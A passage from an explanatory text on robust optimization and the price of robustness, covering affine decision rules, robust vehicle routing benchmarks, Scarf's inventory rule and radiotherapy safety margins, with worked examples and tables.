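| Reserve | Violation probability as modeled | If the standard deviation is really 30 kg | Highest for any distribution with a standard deviation of 20 kg |
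|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 32.9 kg | 5% | 13.6% | 27% |
| CVaR, 41.3 kg | 2.0% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Exponential bound, 49.0 kg | 0.7% | 5.1% | 14% |
| Chebyshev, 87.2 kg | 0.0007% | 0.2% | 5% |

The exponential bound's margin is almost exactly large enough for a standard deviation 50% higher than expected, though it looks wasteful if the model is right. Such modeling errors matter in practice. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that violations on new data were rarer and less variable when the planner had better modeled heavy-tailed and skewed forecast errors.

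The planner can get the same protection explicitly, which weakens the insurance argument. Putting 30 kg into the exact formula gives a reserve of 49.3 kg, nearly the same plan as the exponential bound. The planner then knows which error the extra reserve covers and can judge whether that error is likely. With an approximation, the amount of protection depends on the mathematics of the bound. The union bound, for example, adds the most slack when constraints are strongly correlated, whether or not anyone doubts the distribution.

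Distributionally robust chance constraints explicitly account for doubt about the estimated distribution, but some versions are very expensive. One common version covers every distribution within a given relative entropy (KL divergence) of the estimate. If the limit is 0.1, a plan can guarantee a 5% violation probability only if it fails at most 0.27% of the time under the estimate. To guarantee 0.8%, it may fail only about once in 90 million cases. In the distribution problem, Deo and Murthy found that with light-tailed demand, this version raised the cost by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2%. With heavy-tailed demand, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

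*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) nevertheless proves that its relative-entropy plan costs the least of all plans that use the same data and keep the same high-probability guarantee. The two results are compatible because a very demanding guarantee can be expensive to keep even with the lowest-cost plan.

Protecting against a narrower family of distributions costs much less. Deo and Murthy show that if a planner trusts the distribution of each demand but not how the demands move together, protecting against every possible dependence raises the cost by at most a constant factor, no matter how strict the target is. Estimating each demand's distribution separately also takes far less data than estimating their joint distribution, so the individual distributions are often the part of the model a planner has most reason to trust.

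## Recovering losses by letting later decisions adjust

Most of the plans so far are static, meaning they fix every quantity before the uncertain data appear. If some decisions can wait, a static plan gives up objective value for unnecessary protection, and sometimes no static plan exists.

Suppose a store must end each day with between 0 and 20 units in stock, and daily demand is between 80 and 120. No fixed order works, because it would have to be at least 120 to meet the highest demand and at most 100 to leave no more than 20 units at the lowest. But if the store learns the demand before it orders, it can order exactly that amount and stay within both limits every day. The order is then an adjustable decision, which is one made after some of the uncertain data are known.

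Even when a static plan exists, it can cost far more than an adjustable one. The textbook by Ben-Tal and colleagues gives this example:

minimize x₁

subject to x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂ for every ζ from 0 to ρ.

A static plan has to satisfy the first constraint at ζ = ρ and the second at ζ = 0, so it needs x₁ ≥ 2/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.9 the objective value is 20, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If x₂ can be chosen after ζ is known, the objective value never exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The static plan's value is much higher because the plan has to cover two worst cases that cannot happen together.

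### Choosing a rule instead of a number

For an adjustable decision, the planner needs a rule for choosing based on the observed data. Searching through all possible rules is rarely practical. According to the textbook, dynamic programming is essentially the only exact method for problems over many periods, and an inventory with four products is already too big for it.

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, restricted the search to affine decision rules. An affine decision rule makes the decision a constant plus a linear function of the observed data. For the store, the order is

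y = p + qd,

where d is the demand. The planner chooses p and q in advance, and the order follows once d is known. The stock at the end of the day is p + qd − d. This is linear in d, so the planner only has to check the lowest and highest demand:

0 ≤ p + 80q − 80 ≤ 20

0 ≤ p + 120q − 120 ≤ 20.

Ordering what is demanded (p = 0, q = 1) satisfies both lines. So does setting p = 60 and q = 0.5, in which case the store orders 100 when demand is 80 and 120 when demand is 120. The store therefore needs to adjust its order by only half of any change in demand.

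The same substitution works in general. Take a constraint with one uncertain number ζ between −1 and 1, a decision x made now and a decision y made later:

(a₀ + a₁ζ)x + by ≤ c₀ + c₁ζ.

Replacing y with p + qζ and collecting the terms gives

(a₀x + bp − c₀) + (a₁x + bq − c₁)ζ ≤ 0.

The worst ζ is at one end of its range, so the constraint holds for every ζ if

a₀x + bp − c₀ + |a₁x + bq − c₁| ≤ 0.

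This is equivalent to two linear constraints on x, p and q. With several uncertain numbers, each has its own q and its own absolute value. A budget of uncertainty can limit how many of these absolute values are counted.

The result is a linear program if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, as they do for ranges and budgets, and if the coefficient b of the adjustable decision is certain, a condition called fixed recourse. If b were b₀ + b₁ζ, its product with p + qζ would contain the term b₁qζ², and checking the two ends would no longer be enough. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but the textbook converts them into a tractable semidefinite program when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid.

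Inventory problems usually have fixed recourse, because the uncertain demand isn't multiplied by any decision. Affine rules also handle the equalities in these problems, such as "new stock = old stock + order − demand", because the stock level varies with demand too.

A rule based on the observed stock instead of demand would make the problem nonlinear. Today's order would depend on yesterday's stock, which depends on yesterday's order, so the unknown coefficients would multiply each other. The textbook avoids this by running a model alongside the real system, with the same orders but no demand. The difference between real and modeled stock depends only on the initial stock and past demand. The planner loses nothing by using such differences, because affine rules based on them can reproduce every affine rule based on the observations themselves.

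### Three factories and a warehouse

Ben-Tal and colleagues (2004) applied affine rules to a production problem in which three factories supply one warehouse over 24 two-week periods. Demand and production costs vary with the season, with demand ranging from 500 to 1,500 units per period. Unit costs at the second and third factories are 1.5 and 2 times those at the first. Each factory can make at most 567 units per period. The goal is to minimize production cost while keeping the stock between a minimum and a maximum.

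Stellato Group's online example *Robust Production* solves the static version of this problem, with stock starting at 500 units and kept between 300 and 10,000. The plan costs 38,300 if each period's demand can differ from the forecast by up to 10%, and 43,670 if it can differ by up to 20%.

Under a static plan, uncertainty about the stock grows every period because nothing corrects it. Total forecast demand is 24,000 units, so with errors of 20% the final stock can vary by 9,600 units. The permitted range is 9,700, and no static plan can guarantee staying within it if errors exceed 20.2%. If the limits were only 1,500 units apart, static plans would stop working at errors of 3.1%. A planner who sees each period's demand before setting the next period's production has to absorb only one period's error, which requires a range of at most 600 units when errors are 20%.

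How much cheaper is an affine rule? For errors of 10%, a simple rule starts from the static plan, which prepares for the highest demand throughout. In each period it cuts production by the amount that the previous period's demand fell below its maximum. The cut comes from the most expensive factory that always has enough planned output to absorb it. Applying this rule to the published data, and solving the problem again with demand known in advance, gives these costs:

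| Plan | Demand 10% above forecast throughout | Demand equal to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 38,300 | 38,300 |
| Affine rule | 38,300 | 34,100 |
| Perfect information | 38,300 | 33,200 |

When demand matches the forecast, the rule recovers more than 80% of the cost difference between the static plan and perfect information. Because the rule's cost is linear in demand, its cost at the forecast, 34,100, is also its average cost under any demand distribution with that mean.

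The worst-case cost is the same for all three, because the company must make the extra units if demand is high all year, however early it knows. A solver that minimizes only the worst-case cost may therefore return the static plan even when affine rules are allowed. The planner can avoid this by using Iancu and Trichakis's two-step remedy, with average cost in the second step.

When stock limits are tighter, adjustability can also reduce the worst-case cost. The textbook reports an experiment with one product, ten periods, demand errors of 10–50% and no unmet demand allowed. Ben-Tal and colleagues generated random problems and kept the 768 that some rule could solve. They solved each one with a static plan, with affine rules, and with the best rule of any form, which they found by dynamic programming.

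| Worst-case cost of the static plan, relative to the affine rule | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| The same | 38% |
| Up to 2 times as high | 23% |
| 2 to 10 times as high | 14% |
| 10 to 1,000 times as high | 11% |
| No static plan exists | 15% |

In all 768 problems, the affine rule had the same worst-case cost as the best possible rule. But when the objective was to minimize average cost instead, affine rules were often significantly more expensive than the best rule.

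### Limits on what a static or affine plan loses

Static plans lose little in some classes of problems. Bertsimas and Goyal proved in 2010 that a static plan costs at most twice as much as the best adjustable one, by worst-case cost, for problems of the form

minimize cᵀx + dᵀy subject to Ax + By ≥ b,

where the planner chooses x before seeing the requirements b and y afterwards. All quantities and costs must be nonnegative, and only b may be uncertain. The possible requirements must also be nonnegative and symmetric around a center b̄.

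The proof is short:

1. If b is possible, symmetry makes 2b̄ − b possible too. Since requirements are never negative, b is at most 2b̄.
2. Take the decisions that the best adjustable plan would make for b̄, and double them. They supply at least 2b̄, which covers every possible b.
3. The doubled decisions cost twice as much as the originals, so they cost at most twice the adjustable plan's worst case.

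If no requirement can exceed its center by more than 10%, multiplying by 1.1 is enough, and the static plan costs at most 10% more.

As in the drug factory, a static plan does as well in the worst case as an adjustable one if each requirement has its own separate range, because even the adjustable plan must be ready for all of them to be at their highest at once. Adjustability lowers the guaranteed cost of these problems only when the worst values cannot all occur together. The ten towns' total need never exceeds 1,020 units, so a central store that ships after the needs are known takes 1,020 units, while stocking every town in advance takes 1,100.

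Without symmetry, the ratio can grow without limit. If exactly one of n depots will need ten pallets, static planning requires 10n pallets while a central stock requires ten, so the ratio is n. The bound of two also fails when the problem has upper limits, because doubling a decision may exceed them. It therefore doesn't apply to the store or the 768 inventory problems, where stock has a maximum.

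Another theorem from 2010 explains why affine rules did so well in those problems. Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo proved that affine rules achieve the best possible worst-case cost when:

- a single number, such as the stock of one product, describes the state of the system,
- each period's disturbance has its own range, independent of the others,
- orders have fixed limits and linear costs, and
- the cost of holding or lacking stock is convex.

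The theorem doesn't cover several products that share a warehouse, demands linked by a budget of uncertainty, or average cost.

### Where affine rules do badly

An affine rule cannot raise a decision in response to errors in both directions. Suppose a grid operator needs a reserve at least as large as the size of the forecast error, which may be anywhere from −1 to 1. The rule p + qζ has to be at least 1 at both ends of the range, so p is at least 1, and the cheapest affine rule is to hold a reserve of 1 at all times. If all errors are equally likely, the reserve needed averages 0.5. The affine rule is therefore twice as expensive on average as holding only the reserve needed, although its worst case is the same.

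In another of the textbook's examples, restricting the reserve to an affine rule raises the worst-case cost too. Two errors, ζ₁ and ζ₂, lie within a circle of radius 1. The cost is the sum of a reserve, which must be at least |ζ₁|, and a second term, |3ζ₁ + 4ζ₂|/5. The best rule holds a reserve of exactly |ζ₁|. Its worst-case cost is 1.79 rather than 2, because the two terms reach their maximum of 1 at different errors. An affine reserve must have a constant part of at least 1, so it is at least 1 at one of the opposite points (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The second term equals 1 at both points, so the worst-case cost is at least 2, which a static reserve also achieves.

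Letting the rule's slope change at zero solves this problem. The planner splits each error into its positive and negative parts and uses a rule that is affine in both. This piecewise linear rule reaches 1.79 and remains tractable for the circle.

Ben-Tal and colleagues show, however, that a curved rule has no better worst case than an affine one if each uncertain number has its own range, the problem has fixed recourse, and the rule is a sum of functions that each depend on one uncertain number. Replacing each curve with the straight line through its two end points leaves the decisions unchanged wherever every uncertain number is at an end of its range, and linear constraints that hold in all those cases also hold everywhere in between.

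Bertsimas and Caramanis proposed a different approach, called finite adaptability, in which the planner divides the uncertainty set into a few parts and prepares one fixed plan for each. The store could order 100 units when demand is between 80 and 100, and 120 when it is higher. This keeps the stock between 0 and 20, which no single order could guarantee. The store needs to know only whether demand will exceed 100. Since each plan is fixed, finite adaptability also suits yes-or-no decisions such as opening a second shift, which an affine rule cannot represent. But the number of parts can grow quickly. Splitting the range of each of ten demands in half would create 1,024 parts.

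### Savings in a distillation column

In a December 2025 study, Schwientek and colleagues compared their adjustable distillation columns with static ones, which use one operating setting for all scenarios. The table uses the same cost scale as before, with 1 as the highest nominal value. Operating costs of the robust columns are worst-case values.

| | Nominal | Adjustable robust | Static robust |
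|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest investment | 0.339 | 0.387 | 0.504 |
| Lowest operating cost | 0.902 | 0.945 | 1.253 |
| Reflux ratio | 0.59–0.77 | 0.63–0.83 | 1.27–1.71 |
| Column diameter | 0.96–1.01 m | 1.07–1.13 m | 1.26–1.37 m |
| Heat exchanger area, reboiler | 151–167 m² | 189–211 m² | 251–390 m² |

Robustness raises the minimum investment by 49% with static operation but only 14% with adjustable operation. It raises the minimum operating cost by 39% and 5%, respectively. No single column achieves both minima, but the adjustable column with the lowest investment has a worst-case operating cost of at most 1.052, so it is cheaper than every static column both to build and to run.

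A static column must always return enough condensed product to purify the most difficult feed, so it uses more heat than necessary when the feed is easier to purify. It also sends more vapor and liquid through the column, which then needs a larger diameter and larger heat exchangers. Adjusting the amount returned to suit each feed therefore reduces both energy use and equipment size.

The column's equations are nonlinear, so the researchers did not use affine rules. They gave each of the 28 scenarios its own operating settings and optimized these together with the shared design. To keep the problem small, their method adds scenarios only when needed:

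1. Find the best design for a few scenarios, such as the nominal one alone.
2. Keep that design and re-optimize the operation in each of the 28 scenarios.
3. Add the scenarios with the worst costs or constraint violations to the problem, and solve it again.
4. Stop when no scenario is worse than the current solution allows.

Calculating the whole curve of adjustable designs this way took about 19 minutes and gave the same curve as using all 28 scenarios at once, which took more than seven hours. Neither calculation guarantees that the column works under conditions between the 28 scenarios. The adjustable designs also assume that operators can find the best settings for the actual conditions. Operators would probably have to infer one of those conditions, the factor for how the two liquids interact, from the purity of the products.

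### Late information and limited flexibility

An adjustable plan keeps its guarantee only if the data arrive before the decision. In the warehouse problem with errors of 20%, room for 600 units was enough when the planner knew every past period's demand. If reports arrive one period later, two periods of demand are always unknown, and the warehouse needs room for about 1,200. The textbook's models handle this delay by letting each rule use only the demands already reported, which gives a valid but more expensive plan.

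The store's demand report can also be wrong. If it may be off by up to 10 units, ordering the reported demand plus 10 keeps the stock between 0 and 20. That is the entire allowed range, so no rule works if the errors can be larger. The rule that responded to only half of the change in demand fails with any reporting error, because it already used the entire range when reports were accurate.

In some problems, the planner's own decisions affect what will be known. The textbook describes a construction project in which the manager can pay to shorten activities of uncertain length. When an activity starts, the manager knows how long its required predecessors took, but which other activities have finished depends on chance and on earlier decisions. A practical rule therefore bases each decision only on the predecessors' durations. Ben-Tal and colleagues expect even this limited rule to lower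 the price of robustness in favorable cases. The rule brings many independent durations into the same constraint, so their variations can partly cancel, which is impossible in a static plan because each constraint contains only one uncertain duration.

The planner must also be able to carry out the rule. The store's order must be at least 120 units on the busiest day and at most 100 on the quietest, so its supplier must accept orders that vary by at least 20 units. If the contract allows less variation, no rule can keep the stock within its limits, even with perfect information about demand. The cost of the adjustable plan should include any fee for that flexibility.

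## Measuring the premium in vehicle routing and inventory plans

Carriers plan routes and shops order stock before they know exactly what customers will want. Spare vehicle capacity and extra stock reduce missed deliveries and lost sales, but too much of either leads to wasted driving or unsold goods. Researchers have calculated the price of robustness for both kinds of plan, mostly on test problems.

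### Routes for uncertain demand

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, identical vans serve customers from one depot. Each van starts and ends at the depot and carries at most Q units, and each customer is on exactly one route. The planner looks for the routes with the lowest total travel cost. The robust version, as Gounaris, Repoussis and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Memory Programming Framework for the Robust Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, state it, has the same objective but requires

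sum of demands on route k ≤ Q, for every route k and every list of demands in the uncertainty set.

On nominal routes, which are planned without protection against uncertainty, a van may run out of goods before its last delivery or have no room for its last pickup. *Robust optimization of a broad class of heterogeneous vehicle routing problems* (2018) notes that such routes would often fail in this way.

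The price of robustness in routing rises in steps. Suppose two towns are each 50 km from the depot, in opposite directions. Each has four customers who need 24 units, and a van carries 100. One van per town is enough, and the two vans drive 200 km in total. If every demand can rise by 4%, a van needs to carry at most 99.84 units, so the same routes are robust and the price is zero. If demands can rise by 5%, four customers may need 100.8 units. Each van can then serve only three of them, and a third van must visit the remaining customer in each town. A carrier with only two vans would have no robust plan. The third van drives another 200 km, which doubles the total distance and raises the price to 100%. The price stays there until demands can rise by more than 108%, because four vans serving two customers each also drive 400 km.

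### Larger demands in an ordinary routing problem

Sungur, Ordóñez and Dessouky (2008), in *A robust optimization approach for the capacitated vehicle routing problem*, showed that a planner can solve a robust routing problem as an ordinary one with larger demands. Their model tracks the running load of each van. If a van drives from customer i to customer j, then

load after j − load after i ≥ demand of j.

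Each constraint contains only one uncertain number, so in the worst case every demand takes its highest value. Standard routing software can then find the routes. But the plan protects against all customers needing their maximum on the same day, even if the uncertainty set excludes that case.

The extra protection comes from fixing the running loads in advance, although they depend on customer demand. Gounaris, Wiesemann and Floudas (2013), in *The Robust CVRP Under Demand Uncertainty*, let the loads vary with demand and proved that linear functions of demand are enough. This removes the excess protection without adding conservatism elsewhere.

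In a small example, three vehicles carry ten units each. Customers 1 and 2 may each need up to ten units but never more than ten together, while customers 3 and 4 need at most one unit each. The exact robust plan puts customers 1 and 2 on one route and costs 65. If the planner assumes that every customer needs the maximum, customers 1 and 2 each need their own vehicle. The third vehicle must then serve customers 3 and 4, who are far apart, and the cost rises to 80. If the dispatcher knew the demands in advance, the worst-case cost would be 61. Most of the difference between 61 and 80 therefore comes from assuming maximum demand for every customer.

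### Prices on benchmark routes

Sungur and colleagues tested their model on 74 standard problems with 15 to 100 customers. The nominal demands already filled 81–99% of the fleet's capacity. For each problem, they generated five scenarios in which demands rose by random amounts up to a stated maximum, then protected the routes against these scenarios and mixtures of them. The medians below cover only the problems for which the software found the best robust plan.

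| Maximum rise in demand | Solved | No robust plan with the given fleet | Unsolved after an hour | Median added travel cost | Highest added cost | Median worst-case unmet demand of the nominal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 | 2 | 29 | 0% | 14.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 32 | 22 | 20 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 22 | 40 | 12 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 13 | 58 | 3 | 5.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

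At a maximum rise of 20%, 58 of the 74 problems have no robust plan. The problems without a robust plan are mostly those with the fullest vans, so leaving them out makes the medians understate how quickly the price of robustness increases. For the 13 problems with a known price at every level, the median goes from 0% to 1.5%, 3.2% and then 5.4%.

The steps are clearer in individual problems. In one, the price of robustness is zero at the 5% level, 0.1% at 10% and 5.5% at 15%, and no robust plan exists at 20%. In another, the price is already 14.9% at 5%, and no robust plan exists at the next level.

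Travel cost and unmet demand have different units, so a carrier would have to put a price on a missed delivery before it could tell from the table which plan is better. Sungur and colleagues compare the two percentages directly but acknowledge that this is arbitrary. The table also gives unmet demand in the worst case, and on most days the nominal plan misses less than this.

### Where the spare capacity is

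The price of robustness can differ greatly between two fleets with the same total spare capacity. In another experiment, Sungur and colleagues placed 49 customers, each with a nominal demand of 100 units, in four clusters, three with 13 customers and one with ten. Each of the four vans could carry 1,500 units.

When the clusters are far apart, the nominal plan sends one van to each. If every demand rises by 15%, a cluster of 13 customers needs 1,495 units, which still fits in one van. At 20% it needs 1,560, so a second van has to come from another cluster. This explains why the robust plan did well at 15% but became expensive at 20%. The van serving the ten customers had plenty of room, but it was in a distant cluster.

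Moving more customers close to the depot removed this jump. With 25 customers around the depot and eight in each distant cluster, every van passed through the central area on its way out, so a van that was too full could leave a central customer to another van at little extra distance. By the researchers' measures, the robust plan then outperformed the nominal one in almost all cases.

Leaving the same amount of space free in every van could also work better than the robust plan. Sungur and colleagues tested this with 68 customers, four vans and demand increases of up to 15%, planning the routes as usual apart from the reserved space. A margin of 200 units out of 2,100 prevented all unmet demand and cost less than the robust plan. A margin of 300 cost the same, and a larger one cost more. The 200 units were enough because the customers on a route did not all reach their maximum demand in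 the same scenario, although the robust model assumed they would. However, the planner has to find the right margin by testing, and margins below 200 left some demand unmet.

### Accepting a small chance of a full van

Chance constraints can make routing cheaper, but only if the planner applies them to a vehicle's total load. Sungur and colleagues applied theirs to each customer separately, with a permitted violation probability of 10%, so they set every demand to the level that the customer would exceed on one day in ten. For a van with 13 customers whose demands vary independently, this makes the chance of an overload less than one in a million. The chance-constrained plan was cheaper than the robust plan when demand could rise by 5%, but more expensive at 10% and 15%.

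Gounaris and colleagues instead limited the probability that total demand on a route exceeds the van's capacity. Demand could vary by up to 20% in either direction, with a standard deviation of 4%. Across 20 benchmark problems, accepting a 5% chance of overloading each van reduced travel cost by 1.6% compared with full protection. Accepting 10% saved 3.6%, and accepting 20% saved 5.2%. When the limit applied to the chance that at least one van was overloaded, accepting 5% saved 0.4% and accepting 20% saved 1.1%.

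The savings also came in steps. In one problem with two vans, the cost was 212 both under full protection and at a 1% risk per van. It fell to 195 at 5% and stayed there at 10% and 20%, so raising the risk from 5% to 20% saved nothing more.

These savings are probably lower than an exact chance constraint would give, because the study used a safe approximation that holds for any distribution with the stated means and standard deviations. If demands are independent, the total for a route with ten equal customers has a standard deviation of 1.3%. If that total is also roughly normal, a margin of about 2% would limit the chance of overload to 5%, while full protection requires 20%.

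*Analytics and Machine Learning in Vehicle Routing Research* (2021) notes that methods for robust routing appear to handle larger problems than those for chance-constrained routing. A planner with many customers may therefore accept a more cautious plan because it is easier to compute.

### The cost of emergency trips

A nominal route that runs out of capacity can often be repaired by sending the van back to the depot. In the example with two towns, an overloaded van serves three customers, returns for more goods and drives another 100 km to the fourth. Let p be the probability that a van is overloaded, and suppose an emergency kilometer costs k times as much as a planned one, because of overtime and late deliveries. In planned kilometers, the average daily costs are:

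- nominal plan with emergency trips: 200 + 200pk
- robust plan: 400

The robust plan is cheaper only if pk is greater than 1, where p is the share of days on which each van is overloaded and k is the cost of an emergency kilometer divided by the cost of a planned one. If emergency kilometers cost the same as planned ones, the robust plan can never be cheaper. If they cost three times as much, it is cheaper when each van is overloaded on more than a third of days.

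Sungur and colleagues found a similar result in small problems with 12 customers in four clusters. Their alternative model chose the regular routes together with any return trips needed in each of five scenarios. Its plan cost the same as the robust plan for demand increases of up to 15%. At 20%, one van could no longer carry the demand of three customers, and planning for return trips cost much less than permanently sending vans between distant clusters. They assumed that the driver knew every demand at the start of the day and could reload at the most convenient point. The cost would be higher if the driver discovered the shortage at a customer's door.

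### A robust order plan for several periods

If a shop can buy any quantity, its orders don't have to change in steps, which makes the price of robustness easier to calculate. In 2006, Dimitris Bertsimas and Aurélie Thiele applied the budget of uncertainty to a shop that orders stock over several periods. Each unit left at the end of a period costs h to hold, and each unit short costs p. Customers wait for units that are out of stock.

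Let sₖ be the stock after period k if demand equals the forecast, and let Aₖ be the most that total demand up to then can differ from the forecast. Aₖ depends on the range of each period's demand and on the budget Γₖ. The actual stock can be anywhere from sₖ − Aₖ to sₖ + Aₖ, so the worst cost for the period is the larger of

h(sₖ + Aₖ) and p(Aₖ − sₖ).

Raising sₖ increases the first cost and reduces the second. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, which gives

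sₖ = Aₖ(p − h)/(p + h).

The shop can therefore add a safety stock to the forecast and then plan as if demand were certain. If shortages and surpluses cost the same, the safety stock is zero, however uncertain demand is.

Suppose the forecast is 100 units in each of four periods, demand can differ from it by up to 60 units, p is 4, and h is 1. The safety stock is then 0.6Aₖ. To calculate average costs, assume that actual demand is normal and independent from period to period, with a standard deviation of 30 units. The table compares plans that fix all four orders in advance and leaves out the purchase price of the goods.

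| Plan | Safety stock after each period | Cost if demand equals the forecast | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 368 |
| Robust, Γ = 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2 | 36, 51, 62, 72 | 221 | 273 |
| Robust, Γ = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 36, 72, 108, 144 | 360 | 375 |
| Lowest average cost | 25, 36, 44, 50 | 155 | 258 |

The price of robustness under nominal data cannot be expressed as a meaningful percentage here, because the nominal plan costs nothing when demand matches the forecast. The plan with the smaller budget costs 26% less on average than the nominal plan and only 6% more than the best fixed plan. The fully protected plan costs slightly more on average than the nominal plan because it holds enough stock for four very busy periods in a row, which almost never happens.

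If the shop solves the problem again each period, it sees its actual stock, then orders enough to reach 136 units. Past errors then no longer accumulate, much as with the affine inventory rules. The average cost over four periods falls to 178, compared with 168 for the best possible rule.

### Scarf's rule for a single order

The robust order plan needs a range for demand. In 1958, the economist Herbert Scarf solved the problem for a planner who knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and who places a single order. If the order is y, its average cost is

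h(y − μ) + (p + h) × average shortage.

The shortage equals half of |D − y| + (D − y), where D is demand. The average of |D − y| can't exceed √(σ² + (y − μ)²), because an average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. So the average shortage is at most

½[√(σ² + (y − μ)²) − (y − μ)].

Putting this bound into the cost and minimizing it gives Scarf's rule:

y = μ + (σ/2)(√(p/h) − √(h/p)).

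If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and each unit of shortage costs 4 and each unit of surplus costs 1, the order is 100 + 15 × (2 − 0.5) = 122.5. Its average cost is at most σ√(ph) = 60 for any demand distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The average cost reaches 60 when demand is 160 on 20% of days and 85 on the rest.

If demand is normal, the best order is 125.2 and costs 41.99 on average. Scarf's order costs 42.18, or 0.4% more. The nominal plan, which orders the forecast of 100, would cost 59.84, so both rules save about 30%.

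The price of not knowing the distribution depends on the critical ratio, p/(p + h), which is the probability that the best order meets all demand. The last two columns compare the orders under normal demand and under the worst distribution for each order.

| Critical ratio | Shortage cost (surplus cost 1) | Best order for normal demand | Scarf's order | Extra cost of Scarf's order if demand is normal | Extra worst-case cost of the normal order |
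|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 4 | 125.2 | 122.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 138.4 | 140.0 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 19 | 149.3 | 161.9 | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 49 | 161.6 | 202.9 | 42% | 12% |
| 99% | 99 | 169.8 | 247.7 | 85% | 27% |

Scarf's order is smaller than the normal one at a ratio of 80% and larger at 90%, with the crossover at about 88%, so robust orders are not always larger. Between 50% and 90%, Scarf's rule adds almost no cost but also gives almost no extra protection, because the normal order is nearly as good in the worst case.

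Above 95%, the price grows quickly. At 99%, Scarf's rule protects against a distribution in which demand is 97 on most days and 398 on one day in a hundred. A planner who knows that demand never exceeds 200 can exclude this case and order far less. The price is high for the same reason as with the Chebyshev bound on the van's load, which is that the mean and standard deviation give little information about rare, extreme values.

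At ordinary critical ratios, an error in the shortage cost matters more than an error in the distribution. Suppose the planner knows that demand is normal but assumes that a lost sale costs 4 when it costs 9 because some disappointed customers don't come back. The planner orders 125.2 instead of 138.4 and pays 12% more than necessary. Using Scarf's rule with the correct shortage cost would add only 0.1% to the minimum cost.

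### From test problems to operating firms

The routing percentages are a poor guide to what a particular carrier would pay. The benchmarks fix the number of vans, but a carrier can often hire another for a day. With the extra van, many of the problems listed as having no robust plan would have one, at a price that includes the hire. The benchmark prices also count only travel, not loading time, overtime or penalties for late delivery.

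Demand errors also differ between the benchmarks and practice. Sungur and colleagues drew theirs at random, so high demand from one customer often coincided with lower demand from another on the same route. Before a holiday, most customers may order more at once. Nominal routes then fail together, when spare vans are hardest to hire. A small margin that worked in the benchmarks could be too small on those days.

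The pattern of steps is more likely to carry over, because it comes from having to fit each customer's whole order into a van of limited size. The same goes for the advantage of having spare capacity near the customers who may need it.

None of these routing studies measured a carrier's costs before and after it adopted robust routes. Gounaris, Repoussis and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks with up to 483 customers. They mention that Sungur and co-authors later applied a variant of the 2008 model to a courier delivery problem. The logistics tutorial's typhoon routes were simulated, and the online-grocery test altered real demand with random factors. The inventory figures above are calculations for assumed distributions.

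A carrier can get a more relevant figure from its own records. It can plan nominal and robust routes for past days using only the forecasts available at the time, run both plans against the orders that arrived, and cost the extra trips each plan needed at the rates the carrier paid.

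## Comparing robust radiotherapy plans with safety margins

A radiotherapy team may not find out for a long time that part of a tumor received too little radiation, so planners build in protection from the start, traditionally by irradiating a safety margin around the tumor. A robust plan can therefore be compared with either a nominal plan or a plan with a margin. It usually delivers more radiation to healthy tissue than a nominal plan, and this increase is the price of robustness in the default sense. However, it may deliver less to healthy tissue than a plan with a margin.

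### How a margin protects the target

External beam radiotherapy aims radiation at a tumor from several directions. The beams overlap in the tumor, so it receives a higher dose than the tissue along each beam's path. Treatment typically takes place every weekday for four to six weeks. The target is the volume that must receive the prescribed dose, measured in gray (Gy). It usually includes some tissue around the visible tumor that may contain cancer cells. Organs at risk are healthy organs nearby, such as the lungs, the spinal cord and the salivary glands.

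The target is rarely exactly where the plan assumes. Setup errors are differences between the patient's planned and actual positions on the treatment table. A systematic error is the same in every session, for example because the patient lay differently during the planning scan. A random error changes from session to session. Breathing also moves tumors in the chest and abdomen while the beam is on.

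A margin extends the high-dose region beyond the target in every direction, so that the target stays inside when it moves. Van Herk, McKenzie and Mijnheer (2000), in *The width of margins in radiotherapy treatment plans*, state the aim as keeping every part of the target above, for instance, 95% of the prescribed dose. The best-known recipe for the width, which van Herk published with other co-authors in the same year, is

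margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ,

where Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors and σ that of the random errors. Its goal is a dose of at least 95% throughout the target for 90% of patients, so it works like a chance constraint with ε = 10%.

The first term covers the systematic error, which shifts the whole target by the same amount in every session. If the errors along the three axes are independent and normal, the total shift is less than 2.5Σ for 90% of patients.

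Random errors average out over many sessions, but they blur the edge of the high-dose region. Even without them, the dose falls gradually at the edge. If this fall follows a normal curve with standard deviation σₚ, the dose reaches 95% at 1.64σₚ inside the point where it is 50%. Blurring raises the standard deviation to √(σ² + σₚ²), so the margin must grow by 1.64(√(σ² + σₚ²) − σₚ). The term 0.7σ approximates this increase for σₚ = 3.2 mm.

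With both errors at 2 mm, the margin is 5 + 1.4 = 6.4 mm. A spherical tumor with a radius of 20 mm then requires a treated volume with a radius of 26.4 mm, which is 2.3 times the tumor's volume. If better positioning halves both errors, the ratio falls to 1.56.

Other margin recipes are designed for different levels of protection. The table shows three of the recipes collected in *4DCT and CBCT based PTV margin in Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy(SBRT)*, applied to the same tumor and errors.

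| Recipe | Stated goal | Margin | Treated volume relative to tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Herk: 2.5Σ + 0.7σ | At least 95% of the dose throughout the target for 90% of patients | 6.4 mm | 2.3 |
| Stroom: 2Σ + 0.7σ | 95% of the dose to 99% of the target on average | 5.4 mm | 2.0 |
| Parker: Σ + √(σ² + Σ²) | At least 95% of the dose throughout and the full dose to 95% of the volume, with no probability given | 4.8 mm | 1.9 |

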